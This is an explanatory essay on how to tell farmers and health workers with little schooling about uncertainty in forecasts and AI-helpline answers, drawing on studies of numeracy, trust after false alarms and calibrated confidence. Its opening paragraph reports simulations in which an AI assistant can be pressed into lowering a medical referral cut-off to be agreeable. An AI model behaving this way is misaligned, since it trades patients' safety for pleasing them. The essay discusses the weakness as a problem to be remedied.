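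These were simulations, and two of the researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing method. The weakness they found matters especially for referral, because a cut-off is useless if the assistant can lower it to be agreeable. One remedy is to let only a nurse clear an emergency once the software has flagged it. This will lengthen the nurses' queue and annoy some women who are well.

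### "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy"

People who use these tools often misunderstand how they work. Vota (2025), in *How Do You Explain ChatGPT to a Community Health Worker?*, describes research in rural Uttar Pradesh, India, in which community health workers watched a video of an AI app diagnosing pneumonia. Many assumed it worked like a human brain, or was just counting heartbeats and breaths. They thought such an app could also diagnose hunger, cancer and pregnancy problems. One called it trustworthy because it was a machine.

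Vota concludes that health workers need to learn how AI fails before they learn how to operate it. He also points out that "probably pneumonia" is hard to act on for someone who needs a definite instruction, which is a fair argument for not passing the service's doubt on to that person.

People may get around any cut-off by asking again. In the same research, 12 of the workers said they would respond to a wrong diagnosis by running the app two or three times, until it gave the answer they expected. A language model's output varies between attempts, so if a doubtful question has a 20% chance of scoring above the cut-off each time, someone who asks three times has a 49% chance of getting an answer. A service can prevent this by recognising repeated questions from the same number and keeping the referral in place.

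Abstaining may increase trust. The ASHAs had been warned in training that ASHABot could be wrong, but they generally believed its answers, especially because it sometimes replied that it didn't know. One had mixed up the vaccines of two babies of different ages. She asked the bot, and stopped worrying when it replied that the missed doses could wait until the next month. ASHAs had sometimes been scolded for not knowing basic things, so a private answer was a relief, but a supervisor should probably have heard about this mistake, however high the bot's confidence.

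That trust is a problem because the invented helpline still sends 35 wrong answers each day, without a hedge, to people who have learned to expect no answer when it is unsure. A high confidence score doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. Saketos and colleagues tested models on a set of medical exam questions and found that when all 20 of a model's answers to a question agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for one small model and 68% for a smaller one.

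Staff won't find these errors in their normal work, because they see only the questions the service refers to them. If the service becomes overconfident about one kind of question, it stops referring those questions and no longer receives corrections on them. The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose starts by assuming that answers at every confidence level are unreliable, and refers questions at each level until experts have checked enough of them to justify answering. A simpler safeguard is to send staff a random 10 of the 700 confident answers each day. At a 5% error rate, they would find about one mistake every two days, and the checking would take a tenth of the time they have for people who are waiting.

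## Whether people with little schooling understand a chance or a warning

All three policies assume that people understand the message, and stating the chance assumes the most understanding. In 2019, the polling company Gallup asked people in 141 countries whether 10% is bigger than, smaller than or the same as 1 out of 10. Bruine de Bruin and Slovic (2021) analysed the answers of about 150,000 of them in *Low numeracy is associated with poor financial well-being around the world*. In low-income countries, 76% did not answer that the two are the same, compared with 73% in lower-middle-income countries such as India and 32% in rich ones. University graduates in low-income countries did only about as well as people with no more than elementary schooling in rich countries.

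When people in low-income countries were asked to compare 10% with the same chance given as a count, half gave no answer, 15% said that 10% was bigger and 11% said that it was smaller. The question tests only whether people can convert a percentage into a count. Someone who can't may still know that 80% is more than 20%, which is enough for many decisions. People who know exactly what a number means can still choose badly, and experiments with farmers have mostly tested their choices rather than their understanding.

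### Selling tea in the rain

In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) had 1,212 coffee farmers in Karnataka, India, play two games. In one, the farmers advised an imaginary trader which of two villages to visit. One village might have a 60% chance of rain and the other 90%. A trader selling hot tea wanted rain, but one selling cold drinks wanted sun, so farmers could not win by always picking the larger number. After two practice rounds, they played five for points, which the researchers paid out in rupees.

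Farmers picked the better village about 87% of the time, or slightly less if the previous forecast had turned out wrong. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. If all the mistakes came from guessing, about a quarter of the choices were guesses, and half of those were right. Widening the gap between the two villages' chances by 50 percentage points raised the share of right choices by only about 5 points, so similar chances don't explain most of the mistakes.

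In the other game, farmers decided whether a coffee grower should irrigate before the plants flowered and whether to spread fertiliser, making each decision once without a forecast and twice with one. The forecasts gave a chance of rain from 10% to 90%, some as recordings and others as text or pictures. When the chance was 10%, 13% of the irrigation decisions differed from what the farmer had chosen without a forecast. When it was 90%, that share was about 53 percentage points higher. For fertiliser, the share was 5% when the chance of rain was 10% and about 24 points higher when it was 90%.

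The number clearly influenced what farmers did. However, these results only measure how often they changed their minds, without measuring how often they ended up with the better decision.

The same farmers did much worse on direct questions about probability. In the comparison group, 40% passed the test questions on probability and only 16% interpreted forecasts correctly. Surendra and colleagues don't print the questions, which may have been harder than necessary. Still, many farmers who failed the questions must have chosen the right village.

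Training made little difference. Some farmers watched about eight minutes of film explaining probability, with pictures and everyday examples, on top of a film about climate change. They scored 6 percentage points higher on the probability questions than farmers who saw only the climate film, a difference that was barely significant even by a lenient standard. They were no better at interpreting forecasts. Their scores in the games rose by 1.4 points from an average of about 71, which could easily be chance. Precision Development (PxD), the nonprofit behind the Odisha rice calls, reports in *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* (2024) that the trained farmers did better at first, but their lead shrank after a forecast event did not happen. An explanatory sentence at the end of a text message will probably achieve even less than the eight minutes of film.

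The market game came from an online game about an ice-cream seller that Elisabeth Stephens and colleagues built for the Met Office in Britain. More than 8,000 people played it, and those who were shown the forecast's uncertainty made better decisions. But people who choose to play a forecasting game on the Met Office's website are probably better than average at understanding percentages. The Karnataka farmers weren't a hard test either, since 97% could read and 41% had finished higher secondary school.

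### A roulette wheel in Zimbabwe

Subsistence farmers in Zimbabwe are closer to the people a basic phone line has to serve. *Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers* describes games that Patt and two colleagues played with almost 100 of these farmers from seven communities. The farmers bet on a wheel that was half red and half green. A winning bet on red paid 2 Zimbabwe dollars and one on green paid 3, so the best plan was to bet on green every time. In the first five rounds, almost everyone placed some bets on red.

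The farmers then played ten rounds on a wheel marked "good rains" and "drought". Planting maize paid 5 dollars in good rains and nothing in a drought, while millet paid 3 and 2. If g is the chance of good rains, maize pays more on average when

5g > 3g + 2(1 − g), or g > 50%

The researchers kept changing the size of the two areas, and the farmers changed their bets in response. The last five rounds went back to red and green, and almost half of the farmers bet on green every time. Nearly 60% of the women did so, compared with just over 30% of the men.

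People with little schooling can evidently learn to use odds. But learning took fifteen rounds with a wheel they could see, and more than half still made some losing bets afterwards.

The team then tried real forecasts in Zimbabwe, where the weather service already broadcast its seasonal forecast by radio. In 1997, many farmers had taken the forecast to mean that there would be no rain at all. *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005) describes the team's remedy, a short workshop before planting. Raloff, a science journalist, reports that the researchers chose the participants at random and explained the forecast, why it was uncertain and what farmers might plant in response. Farmers who attended were more likely to use the forecast than those who had only heard it in other ways.

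Farmers who used the forecast also had better harvests, but this is weaker evidence. The researchers chose who came to the workshops, but farmers decided whether to act on the forecast, and those who did may have been better farmers anyway.

NASA Earth Observatory (2005) stresses that farmers at these meetings could ask questions. Radio alone doesn't allow that. In *Accessing seasonal weather forecasts and drought prediction information for rural households*, Grey (2019) found that almost half of 217 households surveyed in one Zimbabwean district still got their forecasts by radio. Some said that the forecasts were hard to understand. A farmer could ask an AI voice line whether "30%" means no rain, but she would do so only if she suspected that she had misunderstood.

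### Thirty per cent of what?

City dwellers in rich countries misunderstand percentages too. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain means. Forecasters mean that it will rain on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow. About two thirds of New Yorkers chose that meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most common answer in all four European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Others thought it would rain in 30% of the region, and some people in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 forecasters expected rain.

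The share of people who choose each meaning depends on how the question is asked. In a 1980 survey of 79 people in Oregon that Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, only 3% chose the "time" meaning and 3% the "area" meaning, perhaps because the other options were longer and more detailed. Susan Joslyn, whose students ran the imaginary road company, told Begley in *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* that only about half the population understands a chance of rain correctly.

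How people interpreted a chance of rain made little difference to when they said they would take an umbrella. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance had to be before people would take one. The average answer was 56% among those who chose the forecasters' meaning, 54% among those who chose "time" and 51% among those who chose "region".

Mistaking a chance of losing everything for a certain partial loss could matter a great deal to a farmer deciding when to sow. Suppose a farmer has seed worth 10,000 rupees and none to spare. She reads "Seed sown now has a 30% chance of failing" and thinks that 30% of her seeds will die. She expects to lose 3,000 rupees for certain, but she actually faces a 3 in 10 chance of losing all 10,000. The average loss is the same, so a rich farmer might make the same choice either way, but a family without savings may be able to survive the smaller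 loss and not the larger one.

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac. He meant that 3 to 5 out of every 10 patients would have a problem, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

The remedy is to say what the number counts. The explanation that Gigerenzer and colleagues propose for rain forecasts is about 250 characters long, more than three times the length of the smallest text. A shorter version for seed might be:

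> In 3 of 10 seasons like this, all seed sown now dies.

This takes 53 characters, 12 more than the percentage version, and it's hard to mistake for a promise that most of the seed will live.

People may also be unsure which event a forecast is about. In focus groups, Aitken and colleagues learned that Indian farmers didn't regard rain in April or May as monsoon rain, even if it met the scientific definition. The team therefore ignored any rain before the monsoon had officially reached Kerala, in the far south. Otherwise, a text could have announced the monsoon based on rain that farmers didn't consider part of it.

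### Eight times out of ten

PxD now sends rain forecasts by phone to coffee farmers in Karnataka, and in some calls it explains that an 80% chance means rain "8 out of 10 times". Psychologists often call counts like this natural frequencies. They are appealing because people experience wet days one at a time, not as percentages.

The evidence that counts are easier to understand than percentages is mixed. In the road-salting experiment, LeClerc's students did slightly better with a count than with a percentage. But when Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz described the benefits and harms of medicines to nearly 3,000 American adults in 2011, people understood percentages slightly better than counts.

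Counts can also change how a risk feels. Bruine de Bruin and Slovic mention an American study in which people thought it riskier to discharge a patient when they read that 1 in 10 similar patients became violent than when they read that 10% did. The count probably made it easier to imagine the one violent patient. So if a ministry switched from "10%" to "1 in 10", more farmers might take precautions even if no more of them understood the forecast.

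The best reason to use a count in a short message is that it leaves room to name the days or seasons being counted. "On 10 days like this, rain falls on 6" fits into 70 characters and rules out the misreading that it will rain 60% of the time.

Pictures may help more. An icon array might show a 60% chance as ten small figures with six coloured in. Experiments by Mirta Galesic, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and others found such arrays useful for people who struggle with numbers. The roulette wheel in Zimbabwe was also a kind of picture. An SMS or phone call can't include pictures. WhatsApp can send them, but only 32% of the farmers in the Karnataka games used it, although 69% had access to a smartphone.

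A sender could make a crude icon array from ordinary characters, such as "XXXXXX----" for six days in ten. It uses only ten characters, but someone would first have to show people what it means.

### What people hear in "likely"

Two people can agree on a word for a chance and mean very different things by it. This is a problem even for people who find numbers difficult, for whom words seem the natural choice. In 1951, Sherman Kent, an analyst at the CIA, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they and he warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. They had approved the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

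In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues published a study of how people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, understood the words for probability in the United Nations climate panel's reports. The panel uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. People generally took the words to mean chances closer to 50% than the panel intended, and much the same was true in every language. When the researchers printed the range of numbers next to the word, readers came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished better between the words.

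Words for small risks can mislead people even more than numbers do. Peter Knapp and colleagues told 120 patients taking cholesterol drugs about two side effects. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put their own chance of it at 34% on average, while those who read the true figure, 2.5%, put it at 8%. Patients who read that inflammation of the pancreas was "rare" put their chance at 18% on average, while those who read the true figure, 0.04%, put it at 2%. The patients who saw numbers still overestimated their risk, but by much less.

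An official definition doesn't help if the word covers too wide a range of chances. Gigerenzer and colleagues reproduce a table from the Dutch weather service that uses "possible" for any chance between 30% and 70%. Farmer B, who has spare seed, should wait if the chance of failure is above 50% and plant if it's below, so he can't decide based on the word "possible".

A text message can give both a word and a percentage. "Rain likely (60%)" is only six characters longer than "Rain likely", and a farmer who can't use the percentage still has the word.

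### What India's message tests have measured

India's agriculture ministry has sent forecasts to enough phones to answer some of these questions. Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) describes how focus groups and A/B tests, in which different people get different versions of a message, shaped the 2025 monsoon texts. Aitken and colleagues say that people can use probabilities but that how well they understand them depends on the wording, so senders have to test each message.

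Published results on understanding are harder to find. A year earlier, the ministry and its partners had texted rainfall forecasts to about 9 million farmers. PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024* lists "Are farmers able to comprehend the SMS weather forecasts they receive?" among its research questions, but the results field is empty. PxD's *Digital delivery of weather forecasts to millions of farmers* reports that 90% of 339 surveyed farmers found the information useful and 89% wanted more. These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure understanding, because a farmer who thinks "30%" is a promise of dry weather may also find the forecast very useful.

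PxD also says, without figures, that farmers on the coffee service who were told the chance of rain formed more precise expectations of the weather than those who were told only an amount. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* adds that farmers liked knowing the odds.

### Remembering a spoken warning

Almost anyone can understand "don't harvest for 14 days". The difficulty is remembering it for 14 days after hearing it once.

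Patients immediately forget 40–80% of what medical staff tell them, and almost half of what they do remember is wrong, according to Roy Kessels's 2003 review of the research. In 1998, Peter Houts and colleagues read 21 American college students long lists of instructions for looking after someone with a fever or a sore mouth. The students remembered 14% of the instructions when they only listened, and 85% when they also had simple drawings to look at. In a later study, adults who could barely read recalled 85% of such instructions with drawings, and still knew 71% four weeks later.

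The lists had 38 and 50 items, so one would expect a figure far higher than 14% for the three or four rules in a phone message. The drawings are still a problem for voice lines, which can't send them. One solution would be to hand out a printed card when people register, so that the voice can say "look at picture four".

Putting the warning first probably helps. In the 1970s, the psychologist Philip Ley found that patients remembered best what a doctor told them at the start, and that they recalled a larger share of the instructions when those came first. Experiments with word lists show that people also remember the last few items well if they are tested straight away, so the middle is the worst place for a warning.

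PxD's *Precision Forecasting* (2025) reports that 77% of surveyed coffee farmers listened to the whole forecast. One of PxD's sample forecasts takes only about 12 seconds to read aloud, so nearly a quarter of farmers may miss the end of even a very short voice message.

A warning at the start has to make sense before the caller knows what it is about. "Do not harvest for 14 days after spraying" is confusing if nobody has mentioned spraying yet. This version can stand alone:

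> If you spray this maize, don't pick any for 14 days.

The warning takes about four and a half seconds to say, so an operator has time to include it at both the start and end of a call. Repetition helped students who saw a tornado alert during a card game. However, Ley's patients were in a room with a doctor, and neither group received the information over a poor phone connection in a field.

A caller who remembers the warning may still apply it incorrectly, just as some American patients understood "twice daily" but couldn't count out the tablets.

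### How many would misread the number?

Whether to send farmers an instruction or the chance itself depends partly on how many would misread the number. In the earlier example, with forecasts of 10%, 30% and 60%, the best instructions cost the average farmer 400 rupees over three seasons. The table shows how many rupees it would cost to state the chance instead, for two estimates of how many people can't use it.

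| Farmers who can't use the number | If they guess | If they do what they usually do |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, as the village game implies | 550 | 175 |
| 73%, as in Gallup's poll for lower-middle-income countries | 1,606 | 511 |

In the last column, A waits every year and B plants every year, as they would without a forecast. Instructions do better in three of the four cases, but their cost is 400 rupees only if everyone understands and follows them. The error rate for the clearest medicine labels was 11%. If the same share of people misread the instruction and guess, its cost rises to about 600 rupees, and stating the chance does better in three of the four cases.

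The outcome therefore depends as much on what confused people do as on how many there are. Most people with years of experience have no reason to toss a coin, so the last column is probably closer to the truth. In that case, instructions that everyone understands do better only if more than 57% of farmers can't use the number. Gallup's figure is above that, but the figure from the game is far below it.

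Neither figure comes from people reading a text message. The farmers in Karnataka were given two chances side by side and only had to compare them. A text gives one chance, which the farmer has to compare with what she stands to lose. The other games made that comparison easy, because the right point to switch was 50% in the irrigation and fertiliser rounds and with maize and millet. A player could win by treating anything above half as "yes" and anything below as "no".

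That habit would hurt farmer A, who should wait whenever the chance of failure is above 20%. If she understands "30%" but thinks it means the seed will probably be fine, she plants and loses an extra 1,000 rupees on average. If every A did this and every B chose correctly, stating the chance would cost 500 rupees per farmer over the three seasons, more than giving instructions would, even though every farmer had understood the number. LeClerc's students made a milder version of the same mistake, since their cut-offs were also too high.

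Practice might correct this where forecasts are frequent, but sowing forecasts come too rarely for that. A farmer who gets a rain forecast every five days would have as much practice in two and a half months as Patt's players had in their first fifteen rounds, and could check each forecast by looking outside.

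## What a wrong forecast does to trust

A farmer can see for herself when a forecast is wrong. Suppose a recorded call gives a 70% chance of rain and the next five days are dry. She may remember that a 70% chance meant it might stay dry, or she may decide that the calls aren't worth answering. Supporters of stating the chance hope that it encourages the first reaction. Opponents reply that people won't trust a service much in the first place if it keeps admitting doubt.

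Suppose a farmer thinks a new forecasting service is equally likely to be good or useless. When a good service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. With a useless one, it rains half the time whatever the forecast. If the service forecasts a 70% chance of rain and the weather stays dry, her estimate that the service is good falls from 50% to 37.5% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5)). If it rains, her estimate rises to 58%.

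Now suppose the service had just said "rain", and she expects a good service to be right 95% of the time when it is that definite. Her estimate of the chance that the service is good falls to 9% if it stays dry and rises to 66% if it rains. For someone who reasons like this, a service that states the chance of rain gains slightly less trust when it rains but loses much less when it stays dry.

### Coffee farmers who stopped picking up

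The evidence from farmers in Karnataka, India, is less clear. In April 2024, PxD and the Coffee Board of India began phoning coffee farmers there with rain forecasts. By August, about 27,000 farmers were scheduled to receive a recorded call every five days, with a forecast for the next five days in an 18-by-18-kilometre area. The system tried each number up to three times.

Every forecast included an expected amount of rain, such as one inch, and some also gave the chance of rain. Surendra and colleagues randomly chose which version each village received. They added farmers in three rounds, and the table shows the number of villages in each group.

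| What farmers received | April | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and chance | 34 | 160 | 73 |
| Amount and chance, plus separate calls explaining chances | 31 | 166 | – |
| Amount, chance and farming advice | – | – | 73 |
| Amount only | – | 167 | 80 |
| Amount and farming advice | – | – | 72 |
| No forecast | – | 78 | 37 |

Surendra and colleagues used a natural experiment, since the weather made forecasts fail at random and nobody could have arranged that. They checked each forecast against satellite rainfall data and recorded whether farmers answered the next call. They counted a forecast as wrong if it gave an event at least a 50% chance and the event didn't happen. By that rule, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always gives a 70% chance would be counted as wrong three times in ten.

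Farmers answered about 61% of calls after a correct forecast and fewer after a false alarm, when the service had predicted rain and none fell. The January 2025 draft by Surendra and colleagues reports a drop of 15%, while PxD's *Lab-in-the-field and Weather Forecast Service Experiment with Coffee Farmers*, a later registry entry, reports 4.5%.

The two figures come from different calculations and use different units. The draft's first estimate, adjusted for farmers' age, schooling and similar traits, is a drop of 9.2 percentage points, which is 15% of 60.6%. The second, which compares each farmer's response after a false alarm with the same farmer's response at other times, is a drop of 4.5 percentage points. The registry reports this as "4.5%", but on the same scale as the 15% it would be about 7%. The second estimate is safer because it doesn't count a farmer who rarely answers the phone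 as one who has lost trust. At that rate, about 1,200 fewer farmers out of 27,000 would answer the next call.

After rain that the service hadn't predicted, the drop was 3.4 points. This figure is less certain because most calls went out during the monsoon, when the service seldom predicted dry weather.

Stating the chance made almost no difference to any of this:

| | Amount and chance | Amount only |
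|---|---|---|
| Calls answered after a correct forecast | 60.8% | 60.1% |
| Change after a forecast of rain and no rain | −9.8 points | −8.3 points |
| Change after less rain than forecast | −3.4 points | −3.0 points |

These drops are closer to the larger estimate than to the safer one, so the comparison between the columns is more reliable than the size of the drops. The gap between 9.8 and 8.3 is small enough to be random. Farmers who heard the probability were just as willing to answer (first row), which is evidence against the view of those who oppose stating it. However, these farmers were no more forgiving (second row), so the results don't support the case for stating it either.

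The two versions were also less different than they could have been, because farmers in both groups were told in an introductory call when they joined that forecasts are not a guarantee, and "one inch expected" is already less definite than "it will rain".

A farmer may also miss a call because he is out working in dry weather, so Surendra and colleagues controlled for current rainfall. They also surveyed some of the farmers by phone. Normally, 54% had used the service's forecasts for a decision in the past month, but after a false alarm the share was 14.5 points lower. Reported trust in the service fell by only 3 points, which could be due to chance, so some farmers may have stopped using the forecasts without telling an interviewer that they distrusted them.

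The farmers with the most to lose from bad weather were the quickest to stop answering. The drop was larger among those without working irrigation, those more averse to risk and those who grew Arabica, the more weather-sensitive kind of coffee. But the drop was smaller where rainfall had varied most since 2000, at 6.2 points compared with 11.1 elsewhere. People there may be more used to surprising weather.

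Farmers who stop listening to forecasts probably lose something useful. In a survey of 334 farmers, about 51% of those who received forecasts correctly predicted roughly how much rain would fall in the next five days, compared with 37% of those who didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant.

### The first five calls

Surendra and colleagues describe trust as a number between 0 and 1 that moves after every forecast:

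new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × result

The result is 1 if the forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong. The step s is a constant, θ, divided by the number of the forecast, so each result moves trust less than the one before. In their worked example, trust starts at 0.5 and θ is 0.2, which makes the first three steps 0.2, 0.1 and 0.067. A second formula converts trust into the chance that the farmer answers the next call:

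chance of answering = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (trust − 0.5)))

Take two farmers who each receive two right forecasts and one wrong one, in a different order. The chance of answering is in brackets.

| | Wrong, right, right | Right, right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 (50%) | 0.5 (50%) |
| After forecast 1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 (27%) | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.60 (73%) |
| After forecast 2 | 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 = 0.46 (40%) | 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.64 (80%) |
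| After forecast 3 | 0.933 × 0.46 + 0.067 = 0.496 (49%) | 0.933 × 0.64 = 0.597 (73%) |

The service has the same record with both farmers, but the second is far more likely to pick up. The order of right and wrong forecasts matters only because θ is below 1. If θ were 1, trust would equal the share of forecasts that had been right so far. At 0.2, nearly half of the gap in trust caused by a wrong first forecast would remain after 73 forecasts, which is a year of calls.

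The service's records fit this pattern. A later false alarm reduced answering by 12.9 percentage points among farmers whose first five forecasts included an error, and by 8.3 points among those whose first five were all correct. PxD's registry lists this 4.6-point difference as "4.6%", but it makes the drop 36% smaller. Months later, farmers whose first five forecasts were all correct were also 17 points more likely to say they trusted the service. But everyone in a square receives the same forecast, so these results rest on a few dozen separate sequences of early forecasts, despite the thousands of farmers involved.

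A service whose forecasts are right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting its first five right, and one that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance. An operator could improve these odds by launching in the middle of the monsoon, when some rain in the next five days is almost certain. But farmers would then learn to trust the service from forecasts of rain they already expected, and would carry that trust into months when rain is harder to predict. Testing the forecasts for longer before launch would be a more honest way to earn the same trust.

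The model also treats a failed forecast of 55% the same as a failed forecast of 95%, so stating the chance can't protect trust in the service. Farmers may judge forecasts that way, but checking would require comparing their responses to false alarms by the chance they had heard, and Surendra and colleagues don't publish that comparison.

### Six calls about probability

If farmers lose trust in a forecast after it turns out wrong, even though its stated chance allowed for that, the obvious remedy is to explain what the chance means. From August to October 2024, some of the villages that heard forecasts given as chances also received a separate call every two weeks. These calls explained what an 80% chance means, warned that forecasts can be wrong, and suggested combining them with local information and experience.

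The share of calls that these farmers answered fell by about 3 percentage points. The explanations softened the effect of wrong forecasts, but Surendra and colleagues estimate that the extra calls reduced answering at every error rate, by 7.7 points for a farmer whose forecasts were all correct and by 0.3 points for one whose forecasts were all wrong.

Surendra and colleagues blame "call fatigue", and the farmers also answered fewer of the service's ordinary advice calls. This side effect is serious because the service also gives safety warnings by phone. A farmer who tires of hearing about percentages may miss the call about how long to wait between spraying and harvest.

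The content of the calls may also have done some harm. Among 346 farmers surveyed by phone, those who got the explanations were 8 percentage points less likely to trust the forecasts they used, whatever the source. Before the service began, farmers offered an average of about 26 rupees a month for it. Those who watched a film about probability offered about 2 rupees less than those who saw only a film about climate change, although this difference was barely significant. Farmers who saw a false alarm in the games offered 2.7 rupees less, so the lesson about uncertainty reduced offers nearly as much as an error did.

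A cheaper remedy would be to explain a failure in the next scheduled message, after it has happened:

> We said 70% rain. It stayed dry. That happens 3 times in 10.

This takes 60 characters and doesn't require another call. Its benefit is only a guess, but LeClerc cites research on car warning systems that found people were more tolerant of false alarms when they could recognise the cause.

### Salt on a dry road

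False alarms may also explain why students in the road-salting experiment followed a computer's instructions for only three nights on average. During the half of the game with more accurate forecasts, the computer's advice was to salt on 42 nights, and the road didn't freeze on 25 of them. The advice was still correct because salt was much cheaper than the penalty for an icy road, but it probably looked like a series of mistakes to the students paying for the salt.

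LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested two remedies, issuing fewer warnings and stating the chance of freezing next to the advice. LeClerc's dissertation gives the details. Salting now cost $1,000, and the penalty for not salting on a freezing night was $5,000, so the best rule was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Different groups received advice based on cut-offs from 10% to 40%, and half of the students who got advice also saw the chance of freezing. The analysis covered 354 students, who each played 60 nights, 18 of them freezing.

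| Cut-off for advising salt | False alarms | Missed freezes | Trust with advice only | Trust with advice and chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Students rated their trust from 1 to 6, and no group's average reached 3. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% led to 11 fewer false alarms and four more missed freezes. The change did not significantly affect students' trust, how closely they followed the advice or the quality of their decisions.

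Stating the chance worked better. At the 20% cut-off, students who saw it followed the advice more closely, and the average expected cost of their decisions fell from $1,050 to $991 a night. The best possible decisions would have cost $920. Trust also rose, though the increase was only marginally significant at that cut-off and significant across all the groups combined.

Stating the chance helped the students, but it didn't make the coffee farmers any more likely to keep answering after a false alarm. The size of the chance may be the reason. When a computer advises salting at a 25% chance of freezing, people can tell in advance that the road will usually stay clear. A farmer who was told 95% has no such explanation for a dry week. In the invented example of the new service, a wrong forecast of "95%" would damage trust exactly as much as a wrong forecast of "rain". If the size of the chance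 is the reason, stating it matters most in warnings about unlikely disasters, which will usually be false alarms even when the sender does everything correctly.

Students in every group also saw more than half of all warnings fail. The coffee service told farmers in one district that its forecasts had correctly predicted rain 92% of the time over the previous six years. An occasional wrong forecast may affect trust differently from a nightly one.

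The experiment fits LeClerc's earlier finding that advice and a probability work well together. The August villages in Karnataka could test the combination on a real service, since some heard the amount, the probability and advice about what to do. In one example, the advice gave six weights of fertiliser, three for each kind of coffee, which is a lot to remember from a recording. Surendra and colleagues leave the comparison to a companion paper, *Customizing Weather Forecasts for Climate Change Adaptation in Rural India*.

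PxD's registry entry gives no result for the advice groups. In an earlier summary, PxD reported, without figures, that farmers who heard chances trusted the service more than farmers who heard only amounts, and were more likely to make it their main source of forecasts. The trial's registration, *Weather Forecasts, Advisory and Farmer Belief Formation* (Surendra, 2024), lists only engagement as the main outcome, measured by whether farmers pick up and how much they listen to. Even a clear result on that measure wouldn't show which message leads to better decisions. The trial also didn't test a bare verdict, since every version of the message included an amount of rain.

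### Admitting doubt before anything goes wrong

Giving a numerical range did little harm to trust in two studies, although some officials worry that people will take an admission of doubt as a sign of incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, in which short news texts on subjects such as immigration expressed doubt through either words or a numerical range. The range reduced trust only slightly, while the words reduced it more. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), 10,519 people saw Covid-19 statistics. Adding a range may have made the number itself seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

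That mildly supports saying "60%" and is a reason to avoid "maybe". But a range around a published statistic differs from a chance of rain, and people who read news sites differ from people who rely on recorded calls. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups that discussed a graph of how far breast screening reduces deaths. The margin of error on the graph confused women with less education and made them trust the information less. Women with more education accepted the margin of error and generally wanted patients to see it.

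People can also interpret an expression of doubt in opposite ways. The same review cites research on environmental health risks in which officials gave a range instead of a single figure. Depending on the study, 25–49% of people took the range as a sign of honesty or competence, and 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

These experiments ended before any forecast proved wrong, which is when admitting uncertainty is supposed to protect trust. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested that later stage with 328 British adults in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. Participants read a government announcement about how well Covid-19 vaccines worked, worded with either certainty or doubt, and then saw information that conflicted with it. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government. Their intention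 to get vaccinated also fell more, by a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

This is the best direct evidence that admitting doubt protects a source, but it comes from one contradiction in an online survey. The coffee farmers, by contrast, had dozens of forecasts and could compare each one with their own fields. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, published in 2025, calls for research that follows people for longer. It also suggests that telling people uncertainty is normal might reassure them more if the message comes from someone other than the source that admits the doubt. In Karnataka, the same service sent the forecasts and explained why they might fail, but a farm adviser or a neighbour might have been more convincing.

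### Mistakes that nobody notices

A farmer finds out within days whether a rain forecast was right, but she may never find out whether an AI helpline's advice about a pest was. If the helpline misidentifies stem borer damage as armyworm damage, she sprays and the damage continues. She may suspect that the advice was wrong or that the shop sold her diluted pesticide. In the model, trust changes only when a result is known, so a service could keep trust it hasn't earned if its mistakes go unnoticed.

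People can judge a machine harshly after seeing it make a mistake. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including wrong ones, became less willing to rely on it. Many chose a human forecaster instead, even after seeing the model do better.

When an AI system states its confidence, the damage from an error also depends on how sure the system seemed. In 2023, Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet on the answers of an AI system that displayed its confidence. A few confident but wrong answers were enough to reduce trust, which then recovered very slowly. People also made worse bets afterwards because they had stopped relying on correct answers.

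It is risky for a helpline to tell a farmer it is "90% sure" of a diagnosis unless about nine in ten such answers are right. If she discovers that a confident answer was wrong, she may also start to doubt the helpline's safety warnings, even though they don't depend on the diagnosis.

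## Whether an assistant knows, and can say, how sure it is

Under any of the three policies, a service has to know how likely its assistant's answer is to be right. "Armyworm 70% likely" is worth sending only if the 70% is accurate. "Spray" should become "check, then spray" when the diagnosis is uncertain. The invented helpline cut its error rate from 15% to 5% by holding back doubtful answers, which worked only because its confidence scores were good.

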